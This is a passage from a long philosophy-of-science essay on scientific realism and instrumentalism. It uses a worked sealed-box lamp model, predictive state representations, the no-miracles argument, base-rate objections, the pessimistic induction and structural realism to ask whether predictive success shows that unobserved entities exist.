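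Instrumentalists welcomed the theorem anyway. Many of them had held that theoretical things do not exist but that science cannot do without the words for them. Psillos (2022) explains in *Re-inflating the Realism-Instrumentalism Controversy* that these two claims are in tension, because if a theory is indispensable for prediction, it is hard to say why we should deny that the things it describes exist. Craig seemed to show that science could do without the words.

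But the theorem does not support that denial, because it applies however we divide the vocabulary, so long as a computer can tell which words are on which side. We could remove the word "Moon" from astronomy and still have a theory with all the same consequences about the tides, but nobody would conclude that the Moon does not exist. If Craig's method can eliminate words for things we plainly see, then its ability to eliminate the word "electron" is no evidence against electrons.

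It is also hard to divide a theory's vocabulary into observational and theoretical terms. Rudolf Carnap relied on this distinction but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science*, admitted that he could not draw a sharp line. Putnam pointed out that "red" seems observational, yet biologists use it of red blood cells, which are too small to see. Bas van Fraassen, who is not a realist, objected that the words in a sentence don't determine whether it is about something observable. A sentence can use only observational words to say that something exists that is neither bright nor dark and has no colour, which is hardly a report of an observation. Hempel later had doubts too, and Lutz's *On Hempel on Hempel* quotes him calling this general picture of theories misleading.

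### White phosphorus

Hempel had another objection, about prediction itself. He imagined a small theory in which white phosphorus has five observable symptoms: it smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether, and burns the skin. It also has an ignition temperature of 30 °C, and anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame in warmer air. The theory gives no observable test to prove that a sample is white phosphorus, since other substances might share all five symptoms.

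The symptoms therefore don't logically imply anything about flames. The theory has no observational consequences apart from truths of logic, so Craig's replacement for it is empty. Yet a chemist who found all five symptoms in a sample would conclude that it was probably white phosphorus and keep it out of warm air. The theoretical term helps the chemist make a good prediction that could not be made from the replacement.

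This is a fair objection to Craig's method, which keeps only what follows with certainty. It is less damaging to the instrumentalist, who can write the chemist's reasoning in probabilities. Suppose that 1% of the samples in a store are white phosphorus, and that one in 10,000 of the others has all five symptoms by coincidence. In a million samples, 10,000 are phosphorus and 99 others have the same symptoms, so a sample with all five is phosphorus with a probability of about 0.99. Since white phosphorus bursts into flame in warm air, the chemist can use the rule "a sample with these five symptoms bursts into flame in warm air at least 99% of the time", which does not mention phosphorus. The probabilities in the box model are already written out, so the same method gives rules that do not mention its unobserved things.

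### The box without the switch

Let p be the predicted chance that the lamp flashes in the next second, and let b be the observer's belief that the switch will be at A. The lamp flashes with probability 0.9 at A and 0.2 at B, so:

p = 0.9b + 0.2(1 − b) = 0.2 + 0.7b, and therefore b = (p − 0.2)/0.7

After seeing what the lamp does, the observer revises b by Bayes' rule. Call the revised belief c. The switch moves with probability 0.1, so the belief in A for the following second is 0.9c + 0.1(1 − c), which is 0.1 + 0.8c. The new forecast is then:

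new p = 0.2 + 0.7(0.1 + 0.8c) = 0.27 + 0.56c

If the lamp flashed, Bayes' rule gives c = 0.9b/p. Replacing b with (p − 0.2)/0.7 gives:

new p after a flash = 0.27 + 0.72(p − 0.2)/p = 0.99 − 0.144/p

If the lamp stayed dark, c = 0.1b/(1 − p), and the same replacement gives:

new p after darkness = 0.27 + 0.08(p − 0.2)/(1 − p)

The observer begins with p = 0.55. After a flash, the first formula gives 0.99 − 0.144/0.55, or about 0.73. After darkness, the second formula gives 0.27 + 0.08 × 0.35/0.45, or about 0.33. The model with the switch gave the same two forecasts, and the formulas will continue to match its forecasts however long the record becomes.

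Neither formula contains b or c. The observer can forget about the switch, store one number, and update that number each second from the lamp's behaviour alone. Unlike Craig's axioms, the new rule is no more complicated than what it replaces.

After the first flash, the old program stores 0.75, its belief in A, and the new one stores 0.73, its forecast of a flash. Each number can be calculated from the other, much as we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. A realist may therefore suspect that the new program's register still holds a belief about a switch, on a different scale. Because the conversion works both ways, an instrumentalist can equally say that the old program's belief about the switch was only ever a forecast about the lamp on a different scale.

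### States made of predictions

The approach used for the sealed box also works for any system that has a model with finitely many hidden states, including systems that an agent can act on, as Littman, Sutton and Singh showed in *Predictive Representations of State* (2001). They describe the system's state by a list of predictions about "tests". A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. The list is a predictive state representation if it is enough to work out the prediction for every other test.

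They proved that the list never needs to be longer than the number of hidden states. Suppose there are five hidden states. Each test then has a row of five numbers, its probability of success from each state. However many tests there are, we can choose at most five whose rows give all the others as weighted sums. The prediction for a test is an average of its row over the hidden states, so the same weights give its prediction from the predictions for the chosen tests.

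The box has two positions and no actions, and the two tests can be "flash" and "dark", with predictions p and 1 − p. The chance of two flashes in a row is 0.846p − 0.144(1 − p). Dividing this by p, the chance of the first flash, gives the chance that a second flash follows, 0.99 − 0.144/p, which is the same rule as before. The weight −0.144 is negative, so it cannot be the probability of anything in the box. Littman and colleagues note that negative weights can occur in general.

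Their own example has five positions in a row. An action called "float" moves the system one place left or right at random, except that at either end it may stay put. An action called "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The agent always sees a 0, unless it resets when the system is already at the right-hand end, in which case it sees a 1. Straight after a reset, another reset is certain to show a 1. After one or two floats the chance is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it goes on falling towards 0.2. An agent that remembers only its last ten steps cannot predict this exactly, because it may have floated for longer than that. Two predictions are enough, however. One is the chance of seeing a 1 on resetting now, and the other is the chance of seeing a 1 on resetting after one more float. Together they show how far along the series the system is. (Updating this pair takes a more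 complicated formula, and a list that uses only weighted sums needs five tests.)

Sutton and Tanner (2004) hoped to go further and represent knowledge of the world "in entirely predictive, grounded terms". Such a world model would be instrumentalist, with symbols only for what an agent can do and observe.

Physicists who study complex systems arrived at a related idea in computational mechanics, where two past records belong to the same "causal state" if they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that causal states are the smallest representation that still predicts accurately. In the box, two records belong to the same causal state exactly when they lead to the same p.

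A causal state is a class of records, not a position of the switch. The switch has two positions, but the box has infinitely many causal states, because each further flash in an unbroken run raises the forecast a little, from 0.73 to 0.79 to 0.81 and on towards 0.813, which it never quite reaches. The observer can work out the causal state from the record, though, and can't do that for the switch's position. Whether anything in the box corresponds to a causal state is a separate question, and *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* (2016) describes its representations only as "conceivably causal".

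### Finding the rule without the switch

The derivation of the rule began with the switch. Littman and colleagues also begin their construction from a model with hidden states, and Craig begins with the full theory. A realist can argue that the instrumentalist used the switch model to derive the rule and then discarded it, and that the rule works only because that model was right.

An instrumentalist can answer that the observer could have found the rule by counting flashes. Suppose the observer guesses that the chance of two flashes in a row is always some number m times p, minus another number k. In a long record, the lamp flashes in 55% of seconds. Two flashes in a row begin in 40.05% of seconds, and three in a row in about 31.73%. The guess then gives two equations:

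0.55m − k = 0.4005

0.4005m − 0.55k = 0.3173

Their solution is m = 0.99 and k = 0.144, the two numbers in the rule for a flash. Similar counts give the rule for darkness. The guess is about how much of the past matters for the future, so someone could make it without any opinion about what is in the box. People did reach the rule by way of the switch, but that isn't much of an argument for the switch. Maxwell reached his equations by way of vortices and idle wheels, and physicists kept the equations but dropped the vortices and wheels.

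Counting is much harder outside toy examples. Wolfe, James and Singh (2008), in *Approximate Predictive State Representations*, say that learning exact models of this kind cannot scale to complex systems, so they use approximations. The psychologist Kenneth Spence likewise thought that the direct law from stimulus to response would be too complex for anyone to grasp except in stages, with unobserved variables in between. People may well need unobserved variables to think, but that would be true whether or not the variables stood for anything.

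A mathematical result gives the realist a better argument. In *An Internal Model Principle For Robots*, Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024) consider a robot that isn't given a map. They call it "surpriseless" if its internal state always determines what its sensors will register, so that two series of movements leading to the same internal state never lead to different readings. They prove that, under certain conditions, the internal states of such a robot match the states of its environment step by step. Under those conditions, a robot that predicts perfectly must reproduce the structure of its environment in its internal states, even though its designer didn't put it there.

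But the match covers only differences that the sensors can detect. If two states of the environment would give the same readings whatever the robot did, one internal state can represent both. The theorem is about systems without chance, so it doesn't apply directly to the lamp, though the switch and the punched tape illustrate the same limit.

### Holding the switch still

The realist has a stronger argument, based on what the rule leaves out. Suppose a repairer reaches into the box after the first flash and holds the switch at A. Or suppose a microphone taped to the lid picks up a click whenever the switch changes position. The model with the switch gives a forecast in each case, but the rule can't take the new information into account.

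| After the first flash | Forecast with the switch | Forecast from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The observer learns nothing more | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| The microphone picks up a click | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| The microphone picks up no click | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| The repairer holds the switch at A | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The figures for the microphone follow from the 0.82 probability, after one flash, that the switch was at A. If the switch clicked, the probability that it is now at A is only 0.18. The rule's 0.73 is the average of the forecasts with and without a click, weighted by how often clicks occur.

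The rule also gives wrong forecasts when someone holds the switch at A. If the lamp stays dark in the next second, the rule drops its forecast to 0.43, although the true chance of a flash is still 0.9. In the model with the switch, the observer only needs to record that the switch is at A and change its chance of moving from 0.1 to 0. The same change turns the rule for a flash from 0.99 − 0.144/p into 1.1 − 0.18/p. Both numbers in the rule change because each mixes facts about the lamp with facts about the switch, and someone who knew only the rule couldn't separate them. This is the argument that predicting the effect of an intervention requires the hidden variable, because a record of what the lamp does by itself doesn't determine what it will do when someone interferes with it.

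The instrumentalist can reply by enlarging the list of observables. A click is an observation, and reaching into the box is an action. Littman and colleagues built actions into their tests for this purpose, so a larger rule can cover clicks and repairers and still leave out the switch. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite objected to this kind of move, arguing that if scientists define a term by today's observations, they cannot extend the theory to new ones, as they did when they extended temperature beyond the range of mercury thermometers. Hempel replied that scientists can change the definition when they extend the theory, and that whether we call the result the same theory or a new one is mostly a matter of terminology. But he thought it useful for scientists to regard observations as symptoms of something further, because this prompts them to look for more symptoms.

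But the observer needs some way to find the larger rule, and this gives the realist an advantage. The observer with the switch model can forecast the effect of a click before hearing one. The observer with the rule must first record clicks and flashes, or derive the larger rule from a model that includes a switch. So the switch model and the larger rule differ in content, even though they predict the same flashes.

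The additional claims may still be false, because the lamp's record supports them no better than it supports rival claims about a tape. If the box holds a tape, the repairer will find no switch and the microphone may pick up only a steady hiss. The observer who believed in the switch will then have been wrong about more things than the observer who kept to the rule. If the repairer does find a switch, that discovery shows it exists without any argument from the lamp.

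### What the rule fails to explain

Under the rule, a flash is more likely in the second after another flash, but the first flash does not cause the second. Unscrewing the bulb for the first second would not have changed the chance of a flash in the next. The rule describes the connection between the flashes without explaining it. The switch explains it, because it affects the lamp in both seconds and tends to stay in the same position.

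Hull used a similar argument for a theoretical term, "habit strength". He explained an animal's behaviour by this unobserved state, left by earlier training. Without it, the explanation would have to link a past stimulus directly to a present response, and Hull found it hard to believe that an event could act long after it was over. Hempel thought this sounded somewhat metaphysical, but he saw a practical point in it. Laws that skip over gaps in time or space have usually turned out to have a narrow range and many exceptions, and theories that fill the gaps with unobserved things have often explained the exceptions.

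An instrumentalist can accept that something in the box probably lasts from one second to the next without agreeing that it is a switch, since a tape would last too. But even this is a concession that a strict instrumentalist would refuse to make, because it is a belief about the inside of the box.

Ernest Nagel's version of instrumentalism treats a theory as a set of rules for getting from some observations to others. Philosophers have compared these rules to tickets. The rule for the lamp, for example, takes us from a forecast and a flash to the next forecast. As Psillos reports, Wilfrid Sellars asked what makes such a rule satisfactory, if not that it leads from truths to truths. The truth of the underlying theory would explain why it does. The instrumentalist can answer that the rule's record is reason enough to use it, and that every explanation stops somewhere. Even the model with the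 switch doesn't explain why the switch moves one time in ten.

Some complaints about explanation apply to Craig's theory but not to the rule for the lamp. Hartry Field called Craig's method "bizarre trickery" because it does nothing to explain the phenomena by a few basic principles. Nelson Goodman, who was no realist, complained that a system in which every theorem has its own axiom brings nothing together. The rule for the lamp derives every forecast from two short formulas, so it does explain the flashes if explaining means bringing many facts under a few principles, and fails to only if explaining means saying what produced them.

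Many scientists want to know what unobserved things lie behind their data. Putnam replied to Craig that physicists use the word "electron" because they want to talk about electrons, and that a theory without the word would not let them do so, however well it predicted. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*, which presents a method for finding causal states in data, likewise gives the aim as learning the hidden mechanisms that make forecasts work. An instrumentalist can accept this aim and still doubt that scientists have achieved it. In the example of the box with the tape, a switch would explain the flashes well, but the box doesn't contain one. To justify believing in the switch because it explains the flashes, a realist has to argue that a model that explains and predicts so well is unlikely to be wrong about what is inside.

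## Does predictive success show that the unobserved things exist?

Most scientific realists answer yes, at least for the best theories. They argue that if nothing like electrons existed, the success of theories about electrons would be an enormous coincidence. Philosophers call this the no-miracles argument, because Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (2025) traces the idea to J. J. C. Smart, who argued in the 1960s that rejecting realism meant believing in coincidence.

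### From success to truth

Realists argue from a theory's predictive success to the existence of the things it describes by inference to the best explanation. Someone who hears scratching in the wall at night and finds the cheese gone in the morning uses the same kind of inference to conclude that there is a mouse, because a mouse would explain both facts better than anything else they can think of. Physicists' theory of the electron correctly predicts the strength of the electron's magnetism to more than ten digits. We should expect this match if electrons exist and the theory describes them roughly correctly, but it is hard to explain if they don't exist. Realists conclude that the theory is probably "approximately true" and that the things it describes probably exist.

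Richard Boyd, whom Putnam credited with the argument, applied it to the methods of science as well as to its theories. Scientists use theories about unobserved things to design their experiments. A physicist who builds a particle detector relies on the accepted charge and mass of the electron, and a chemist decides which impurities to remove by considering which molecules could react. Boyd thought these methods work so well because the theories behind them are approximately true.

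### Why new predictions count most

Some kinds of success can be explained without assuming that the unobserved things exist. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through any ten readings on a graph. It could have fitted different readings just as well, so the fit is no evidence that the curve describes whatever produced the readings. An eleventh reading would test the curve, because the curve could easily miss it.

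*Evidence and Elimination* (2025) explains the difference in terms of probability. A test is severe if rival theories give a result clearly different probabilities. Suppose an experiment has 100 possible results, and one theory predicts result 37 with near certainty, while a flexible rival can accommodate any of the 100 by changing one number. Before the experiment, the rival gives each result a probability of about 1%. If the result is 37, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by about 100. The rival's supporters can now change their number to fit, but this does not reverse the shift in the odds, because they had no reason to choose that number beforehand. Scientists need no special rule against such ad hoc changes, since the ordinary rules of probability already penalise them.

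A famous novel prediction came from the theory that light is a wave, which Augustin Fresnel entered in a French Academy of Sciences competition in 1818. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, believed that light consists of particles. He worked out that, if Fresnel were right, a round disc's shadow should have a bright spot in the middle, and he thought this absurd. Another judge, François Arago, did the experiment and found the spot. Fresnel could not have adjusted his theory to fit the spot, because nobody had been looking for it.

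Cases like this led Alan Musgrave to hold that the no-miracles argument can work only if it appeals to novel predictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), some realists, including Stathis Psillos, now defend realism only for theories that have made such predictions.

### Is the argument circular?

Arthur Fine objected in 1984 that the no-miracles argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. Anti-realists doubt that inference to the best explanation leads to the truth about things nobody can observe. The no-miracles argument is an inference of this kind, because it concludes that realism is true on the grounds that realism best explains the success of science. The mouse example doesn't help, because somebody can trap the mouse and look at it.

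Psillos replied that a viciously circular argument has its conclusion among its premises, and this one does not. It uses a rule of inference, and its conclusion supports the reliability of that rule. Deduction is in the same position, since anyone who tries to justify the laws of logic has to reason logically. However, bad rules can support themselves too. For example, a gambler who believes that whatever has failed in the past will succeed next time can argue that, because this rule has always failed him, it will work now.

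Worrall (2011), in *The no miracles intuition and the no miracles argument*, concludes that the ambitious argument of Boyd and Psillos was always bound to fail, and contrasts it with the much more modest view of Henri Poincaré and others. Frost-Arnold, in *The No-Miracles Argument for Realism*, objects that realism, as an explanation of scientific success, neither makes new predictions nor unifies facts that had seemed unrelated. Scientists usually reject such explanations, and many realists say that philosophers should use only the methods of science.

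Frost-Arnold's complaint is a good objection to realism as a general thesis, but it doesn't apply to claims about particular things. Someone who says that the sealed box contains a switch does make new predictions, such as that a microphone on the lid will pick up clicks. The charge of circularity shows that the argument cannot persuade someone who rejects such inferences about unobserved things, but it doesn't show that accepting them is a mistake.

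### How many theories are true to begin with?

Colin Howson made a more damaging objection in 2000. The realist reasons that a true theory would very probably succeed and a false one very probably would not, so a successful theory is very probably true. *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy* (Dyck, 2023) compares this mistake to misreading a medical test. Suppose a test gives the right answer 95% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and one person in 1,000 has the disease. Healthy people so outnumber sick people that most positive results are false alarms. Someone who tests positive has less than a 2% chance of having the disease.

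Suppose that true theories always succeed and false ones succeed 5% of the time. The table shows how the results for 10,000 candidate theories would depend on the base rate, the share of candidates that are true.

| Share of candidates that are true | True theories, all successful | False theories that succeed | Chance that a successful theory is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | about 500 | 2% |
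| 1% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 450 | 69% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 250 | 95% |

Success is strong evidence in every row. In the second row, it raises the probability that a theory is true from 1% to 17%. But realists want to conclude that successful theories are probably true, which follows only if the base rate of true theories is high enough, and nobody knows that rate.

Psillos argued that a low base rate is irrelevant because a theory's truth explains its success and its falsity does not. Dyck replies that having a disease also explains a positive test and being healthy does not, yet no epidemiologist would conclude that everyone who tests positive for a rare disease has it.

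A better answer is to raise the standard for success. Suppose the base rate of true theories is 1% and only one false theory in 1,000 makes novel predictions as good as Fresnel's. Then 10,000 theories will include 100 true successful ones and about 10 false successful ones, so a successful theory has a 91% probability of being true. Devitt (2019), in *The “No-Miracles Argument” Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Fallacy*, likewise answers that realists only ever defended a restricted group of current theories. The higher standard strengthens the argument, but the one-in-1,000 figure is as much a guess as the base rate.

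Scientists also don't pick theories at random from all the possible ones. Leah Henderson pointed out that the relevant base rate is the share of true theories among those that scientists think worth testing. Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann showed how to assess successful theories without knowing that share. If false theories succeed 5% of the time, then at most 500 of 10,000 tested theories can be both successful and false. If more than 1,000 succeed, more than half of the successful ones must be true. In general, a successful theory is probably true whenever the overall success rate is more than twice the rate for false theories.

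Historians could in principle measure the overall success rate, but Dyck sees two difficulties. First, they would have to count every theory scientists tested, including the forgotten failures, because we selected our best theories for their success. Second, false theories that looked good enough to test will succeed more often than arbitrary false theories. If 30% of these false theories succeed, the realist needs an overall success rate above 60%. The realist therefore still has to show that the rate is high enough, but the base-rate objection is not an argument that our theories are false.

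### The survivors

Van Fraassen thinks the success of our theories is no surprise, because scientists throw the unsuccessful ones away. He compares this to natural selection. The animals we see are good at escaping their predators because the others have died out, so we don't need to explain their skill by supposing that they understand their predators.

Suppose 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses. On average, one of them will get all ten right. If we met only that person, we might suspect a special talent, but once we know about the other 1,023, chance is enough to explain the result.

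Critics answer that selection explains why the theories we have are successful, but not why any one of them succeeds. An orchestra that accepts only good violinists will have good violinists, but to explain why one of them, Anna, plays well, we still have to mention her lessons. *The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument* defends van Fraassen by arguing that someone who has explained why we have successful theories doesn't also have to explain why each one succeeds.

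Selection seems to explain the lucky guesser's record on the coin tosses, but the guesser will do no better than anyone else on the next ten. Good theories keep succeeding after scientists have chosen them, often in experiments unlike any that influenced the choice, and selection by past results does not explain this by itself. Van Fraassen can add that the surviving theories describe real regularities in what we observe, and that these regularities continue. The realist will then ask why there are such regularities and why a theory about electrons describes them correctly. Van Fraassen is content to leave these questions unanswered, so he and the realist disagree about whether every lasting regularity needs an explanation.

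### Caloric and the ether

The historical objection starts from Fresnel's own success. He thought light was a wave in the ether, an invisible elastic solid that filled all of space, and physicists now say the ether doesn't exist. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) writes that if Fresnel's prediction of the bright spot doesn't count as success, nothing does, and he uses it as evidence against realism.

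Laudan lists a dozen successful theories whose central terms, according to current science, referred to nothing. They include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medicine, phlogiston, the vital forces of physiology, and caloric, a weightless fluid thought to be heat. Caloric helped to explain why hot bodies warm cold ones, and Pierre-Simon Laplace used the theory to correct Newton's figure for the speed of sound, which was about 15% too low. Laudan thought that for every successful theory whose terms refer, we could find half a dozen whose terms don't. If current theories are no different in kind, we should expect later scientists to abandon the unobserved things in them too. Philosophers call this argument the pessimistic induction.

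He also gave examples of unsuccessful theories that described real things. Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents was unsuccessful for some thirty years, until geologists had heavily revised it. Being right about what exists therefore does not guarantee success. Realists say that approximate truth does guarantee success, but Laudan objected that none of them had defined it in a way that shows why. One proposal was that a theory is approximately true if it has more true consequences than false ones. Such a theory could still have failed every test so far, if scientists happened to test only the false consequences.

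Realists usually reply by shortening the list. They leave out theories from immature sciences and theories that made no novel predictions, which removes the humours and the crystalline spheres. Laudan objected that some realists define a mature science as one in which new theories preserve the old ones, so no case could count against realism. Most versions of the shortened list still include the ether and caloric, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a few such cases are enough to be a problem for realists. The ether's existence can't explain the success of the ether theory, and whatever does explain it might also explain the success of theories we still accept.

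Peter Lewis, a philosopher of physics, noticed that the pessimistic induction can commit the base-rate fallacy too. In the second row of the table there are about five successful false theories for every successful true one, which is close to Laudan's ratio. Yet a false theory in that row has only a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding. If most past theories were false, we should therefore expect a long list of successful false theories, even if success is a reliable sign of truth. A larger share of present theories may be true, because scientists have improved their methods. A successful theory today could then be much more likely to be true than one from 1800.

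But a realist can't use this reply and also insist that only truth explains success. As Dyck notes, the reply treats the ether theory as an ordinary false positive. If false theories sometimes succeed without a miracle, a current theory could also be false and succeed without one. The realist then has to show that the base rate has risen, and Laudan's list provides no evidence that it has.

### Theories nobody had thought of

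In 2006 the American philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that the real problem is the limits of scientists' imagination. Inference to the best explanation can only choose among explanations that somebody has proposed. He argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted their evidence equally well and that later scientists accepted. He called these "unconceived alternatives".

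One of Stanford's examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin supposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. On this theory, children resemble their parents because the parents' bodies supply the material. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered another explanation, that parent and child are alike because both grew from the same inherited material. Darwin missed it because it wasn't among the ideas he was choosing between, not because he was careless.

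The observer of the sealed box could make the same mistake. Suppose the observer compares two models, one with a switch and one in which the lamp flashes at random with probability 0.55. After a few thousand seconds, Bayes' rule will assign nearly all the probability to the switch model. If the box contains a punched tape that the observer never thought of, the calculation won't reveal it, because Bayes' rule only divides probability among the models the observer wrote down.

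Stanford's argument has an advantage over the usual appeal to underdetermination, where several incompatible models fit all the observations equally well. His alternatives are serious theories that scientists came to believe, whereas realists often dismiss the rival models that philosophers invent as no more worrying than the possibility that we are dreaming. His argument is also about scientists rather than their theories, so saying that today's theories are better than the old ones doesn't answer it. The argument fails only if he is wrong about today's scientists. Psillos presents it as an attempt to revive instrumentalism.

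A realist can answer that there are far more scientists now than in Darwin's day, and that they search more systematically for rival explanations. But physicists in 1880 could have said the same about themselves, and nearly all of them believed in the ether. A more promising answer is that some claims leave little room for alternatives. An observer who had never thought of a tape could still be right that something in the box lasts from one second to the next. Stanford's argument is weaker against someone who believes less about the box, and many realists have limited their beliefs in this way.

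### Believing the parts that did the work

Newton believed that the centre of the solar system was at rest in absolute space. His predictions would be the same if the whole system were drifting at a steady speed, so their confirmation did not support this belief. Philip Kitcher holds that no sensible realist would think a theory's success justifies its idle parts, meaning those its predictions do not depend on. If the parts of past theories that scientists later abandoned were the idle ones, the parts that present theories need for their predictions may well last.

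Kitcher applied this to individual uses of a word. Joseph Priestley called oxygen "dephlogisticated air", meaning air with its phlogiston removed. According to Kitcher, Priestley was referring to oxygen when he described how it felt to breathe the gas, but to nothing when he explained what made it special. Christina McLeish objected that there are no satisfactory grounds for sorting the uses this way.

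The ether is a harder case because Fresnel seems to have needed it. Psillos agrees that it was essential to Fresnel's work, but argues that by "ether" Fresnel was referring to the electromagnetic field, which also fills space and carries light. John Worrall objects that Fresnel's ether was an elastic solid and the field is not, so even if Fresnel's word referred to the field, he was badly wrong about what the field is like.

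Laudan thought selective belief would require realists to give up too much. They had always held that evidence for a theory supports all of it, including its deepest claims about what exists. If tests support only some parts, a highly successful theory may contain deep claims that nobody has tested.

This objection is weaker than Laudan supposed, since a realist can believe only the parts of a theory that the tests supported. Identifying those parts before the theory fails is harder. James Clerk Maxwell remarked that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. If asked which part of the theory of light was responsible for its successful predictions, he would probably have named the ether. We can now see that the predictions didn't require it, but only because we have a theory that makes them without it. *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* (Vickers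 2013) considers a recipe for identifying in advance at least some of the parts that the predictions require and some that they don't. Even a partial recipe would help, since a realist who could identify a few of the unnecessary parts would know not to believe those.

### Equations that outlived the ether

In 1989 Worrall proposed structural realism, the view that realists should believe in a theory's structure but withhold belief about the nature of the things that have it. His main example is Fresnel's equations for the reflection of light.

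When light strikes a sheet of glass, some of it bounces off and the rest goes through. Let i be the angle at which the light arrives and r the angle at which it continues inside the glass, both measured from a line perpendicular to the surface. The height of the reflected wave, as a fraction of the height of the incoming wave, depends on the direction in which the light vibrates. If we ignore the signs, the equations are:

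Vibrations parallel to the surface: sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

Vibrations at right angles to these: tan(i − r) / tan(i + r)

For ordinary glass and light arriving at 45°, r is about 28°, so the first fraction is about 0.30 and the second about 0.09. Brightness is proportional to the square of the wave's height, so the glass reflects about 9% of the light that vibrates in the first direction and less than 1% of the light that vibrates in the second.

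Fresnel took the wave heights in his equations for light to measure the movement of the ether. In Maxwell's theory they measure the strength of an electric field, and the equations are exactly the same. Worrall argues that Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about how its properties depend on one another. This would explain why his predictions succeeded and why abandoning the ether did so little damage to optics.

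Even phlogiston theory has some continuity with its successor. Like its supporters, Lavoisier grouped burning with rusting and breathing, and held that smelting a metal from its ore is the reverse process. But equations seldom survive as neatly as Fresnel's did. Newton's laws of motion hold in Einstein's theory only approximately, at speeds far below that of light, so structural realists usually have to say that an old theory had approximately the right structure.

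Mark Newman (2005), in *Ramsey Sentence Realism as an Answer to the Pessimistic Meta-Induction*, finds five serious problems in Worrall's account and prefers Pierre Cruse and David Papineau's version, which uses the Ramsey sentence. The Ramsey sentence also gives the most exact explanation of what "structure" means.

### The Ramsey sentence and Newman's objection

To form the Ramsey sentence of the box model, Lewis replaced its new words with variables and kept old words such as "inside". Structural realists often go further. Grover Maxwell, a twentieth-century philosopher who followed Bertrand Russell on this point, held that we know unobserved things only through their structure. On this view every word for an unobserved thing, property or relation has to go. If a theory is Π(O, T), where O stands for its observational words and T for its theoretical ones, its Ramsey sentence is:

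∃t Π(O, t)

In words, there are some things, properties and relations t that are connected with each other and with what we observe in the way the theory describes. This statement gives only the pattern they form.

Max Newman showed in 1928 that the structuralist's claim about hidden things has very little content. Suppose that, according to a theory, there are three hidden things, the first hotter than the second and the second hotter than the third. The structuralist replaces the word "hotter" because it names a relation between hidden things. The remaining claim is that there are three things and some relation that puts them in order.

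Any three objects can be put in order by some relation. Take a teaspoon, the Moon and Napoleon's hat, and let R hold between the teaspoon and the Moon, between the Moon and the hat, between the teaspoon and the hat, and in no other case. R orders the three objects, and it counts as a relation because in standard logic any set of ordered pairs is one. Three objects form nine ordered pairs, including each object paired with itself, so there are 2⁹ = 512 relations among them, six of which put the objects in order. The theory's structure, which seemed to describe the hidden things, therefore exists whenever three things do. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman, who revived the objection in 1985, concluded that on this view "only cardinality questions are open to discovery", meaning questions about how many things there are.

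Connecting the hidden things to observations doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the box holds a punched tape. The structuralist claims only that some property of seconds comes or goes about once in ten seconds, and that the lamp flashes in 90% of the seconds that have it and 20% of those that lack it. A computer can take a long record of the lamp and invent a history for an imaginary switch, choosing its positions at random with the probabilities that the model gives based on the whole record. It then lists the seconds when the imaginary switch was at A. "Being a second on the list" is a property with the right pattern, so the structuralist's claim is true of a box with no switch.

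For any consistent theory, if everything it implies about observations is true and enough things exist, its Ramsey sentence is also true. Ketland's *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* supports this. So someone who believes only the Ramsey sentence believes hardly more than an instrumentalist, who believes that the theory's predictions are right.

Cruse replied that structuralists have replaced too many words, as did Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi. "Extended", for example, applies to tables as well as to particles, so we understand it without any theory of particles and can leave it in place. Demopoulos answered that the resulting sentence still says nothing beyond the theory's observational content except how many things there are.

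The best reply restricts which relations and properties count. Melia and Saatsi suggest counting only those that are natural or that make a causal difference. The invented list of seconds then fails, because being on the list doesn't make the lamp do anything. Lewis answered Putnam's permutations in much the same way. Demopoulos objects that scientists sometimes make important claims about relations that are not natural, and that we can understand a theory without any view about which relations are natural. The restriction still gives realists what they need, because it leaves the claim that something inside the box has two lasting conditions that affect the lamp differently. That claim could be true of a lever or a magnet, but it is false of a tape whose holes merely have the right statistics. It is no longer a purely structural claim, though, because "affect" keeps its ordinary meaning.

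James Ladyman and Don Ross avoid the objection by refusing to treat relations as sets of pairs. They hold that structure includes what would happen if things were different, and that science describes such connections rather than objects with hidden natures. Newton explained that the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth because the Earth's gravity pulls on the Moon's slightly uneven shape. Physicists have replaced his theory of gravity with Einstein's, but they have kept this explanation and its consequences for other moons.

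### Recent versions

Physicists sometimes find that one mathematical theory has two descriptions that make the same predictions but contain different basic things. Dawid and Franzmann (2025), in *Realism and Ontology in Quantum Mechanics and String Theory*, respond by separating realism from any list of what exists. They think a realist should believe that a theory's whole formal structure is approximately true. In their view, which objects the theory contains depends on the conditions under which observers like us can make measurements, though we don't choose the answer.

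*Cosmology as Representation* (2026) applies a similar idea to the standard model of the universe, in which most matter is dark matter, which nobody has observed directly. On this account, the model succeeds because it gets certain patterns right, such as the correlations between observations and the limits on what observers can tell apart. These patterns would remain even if cosmologists gave up the model's objects. The paper presents this as a way to keep the central idea of the no-miracles argument while agreeing with Laudan about the ether.

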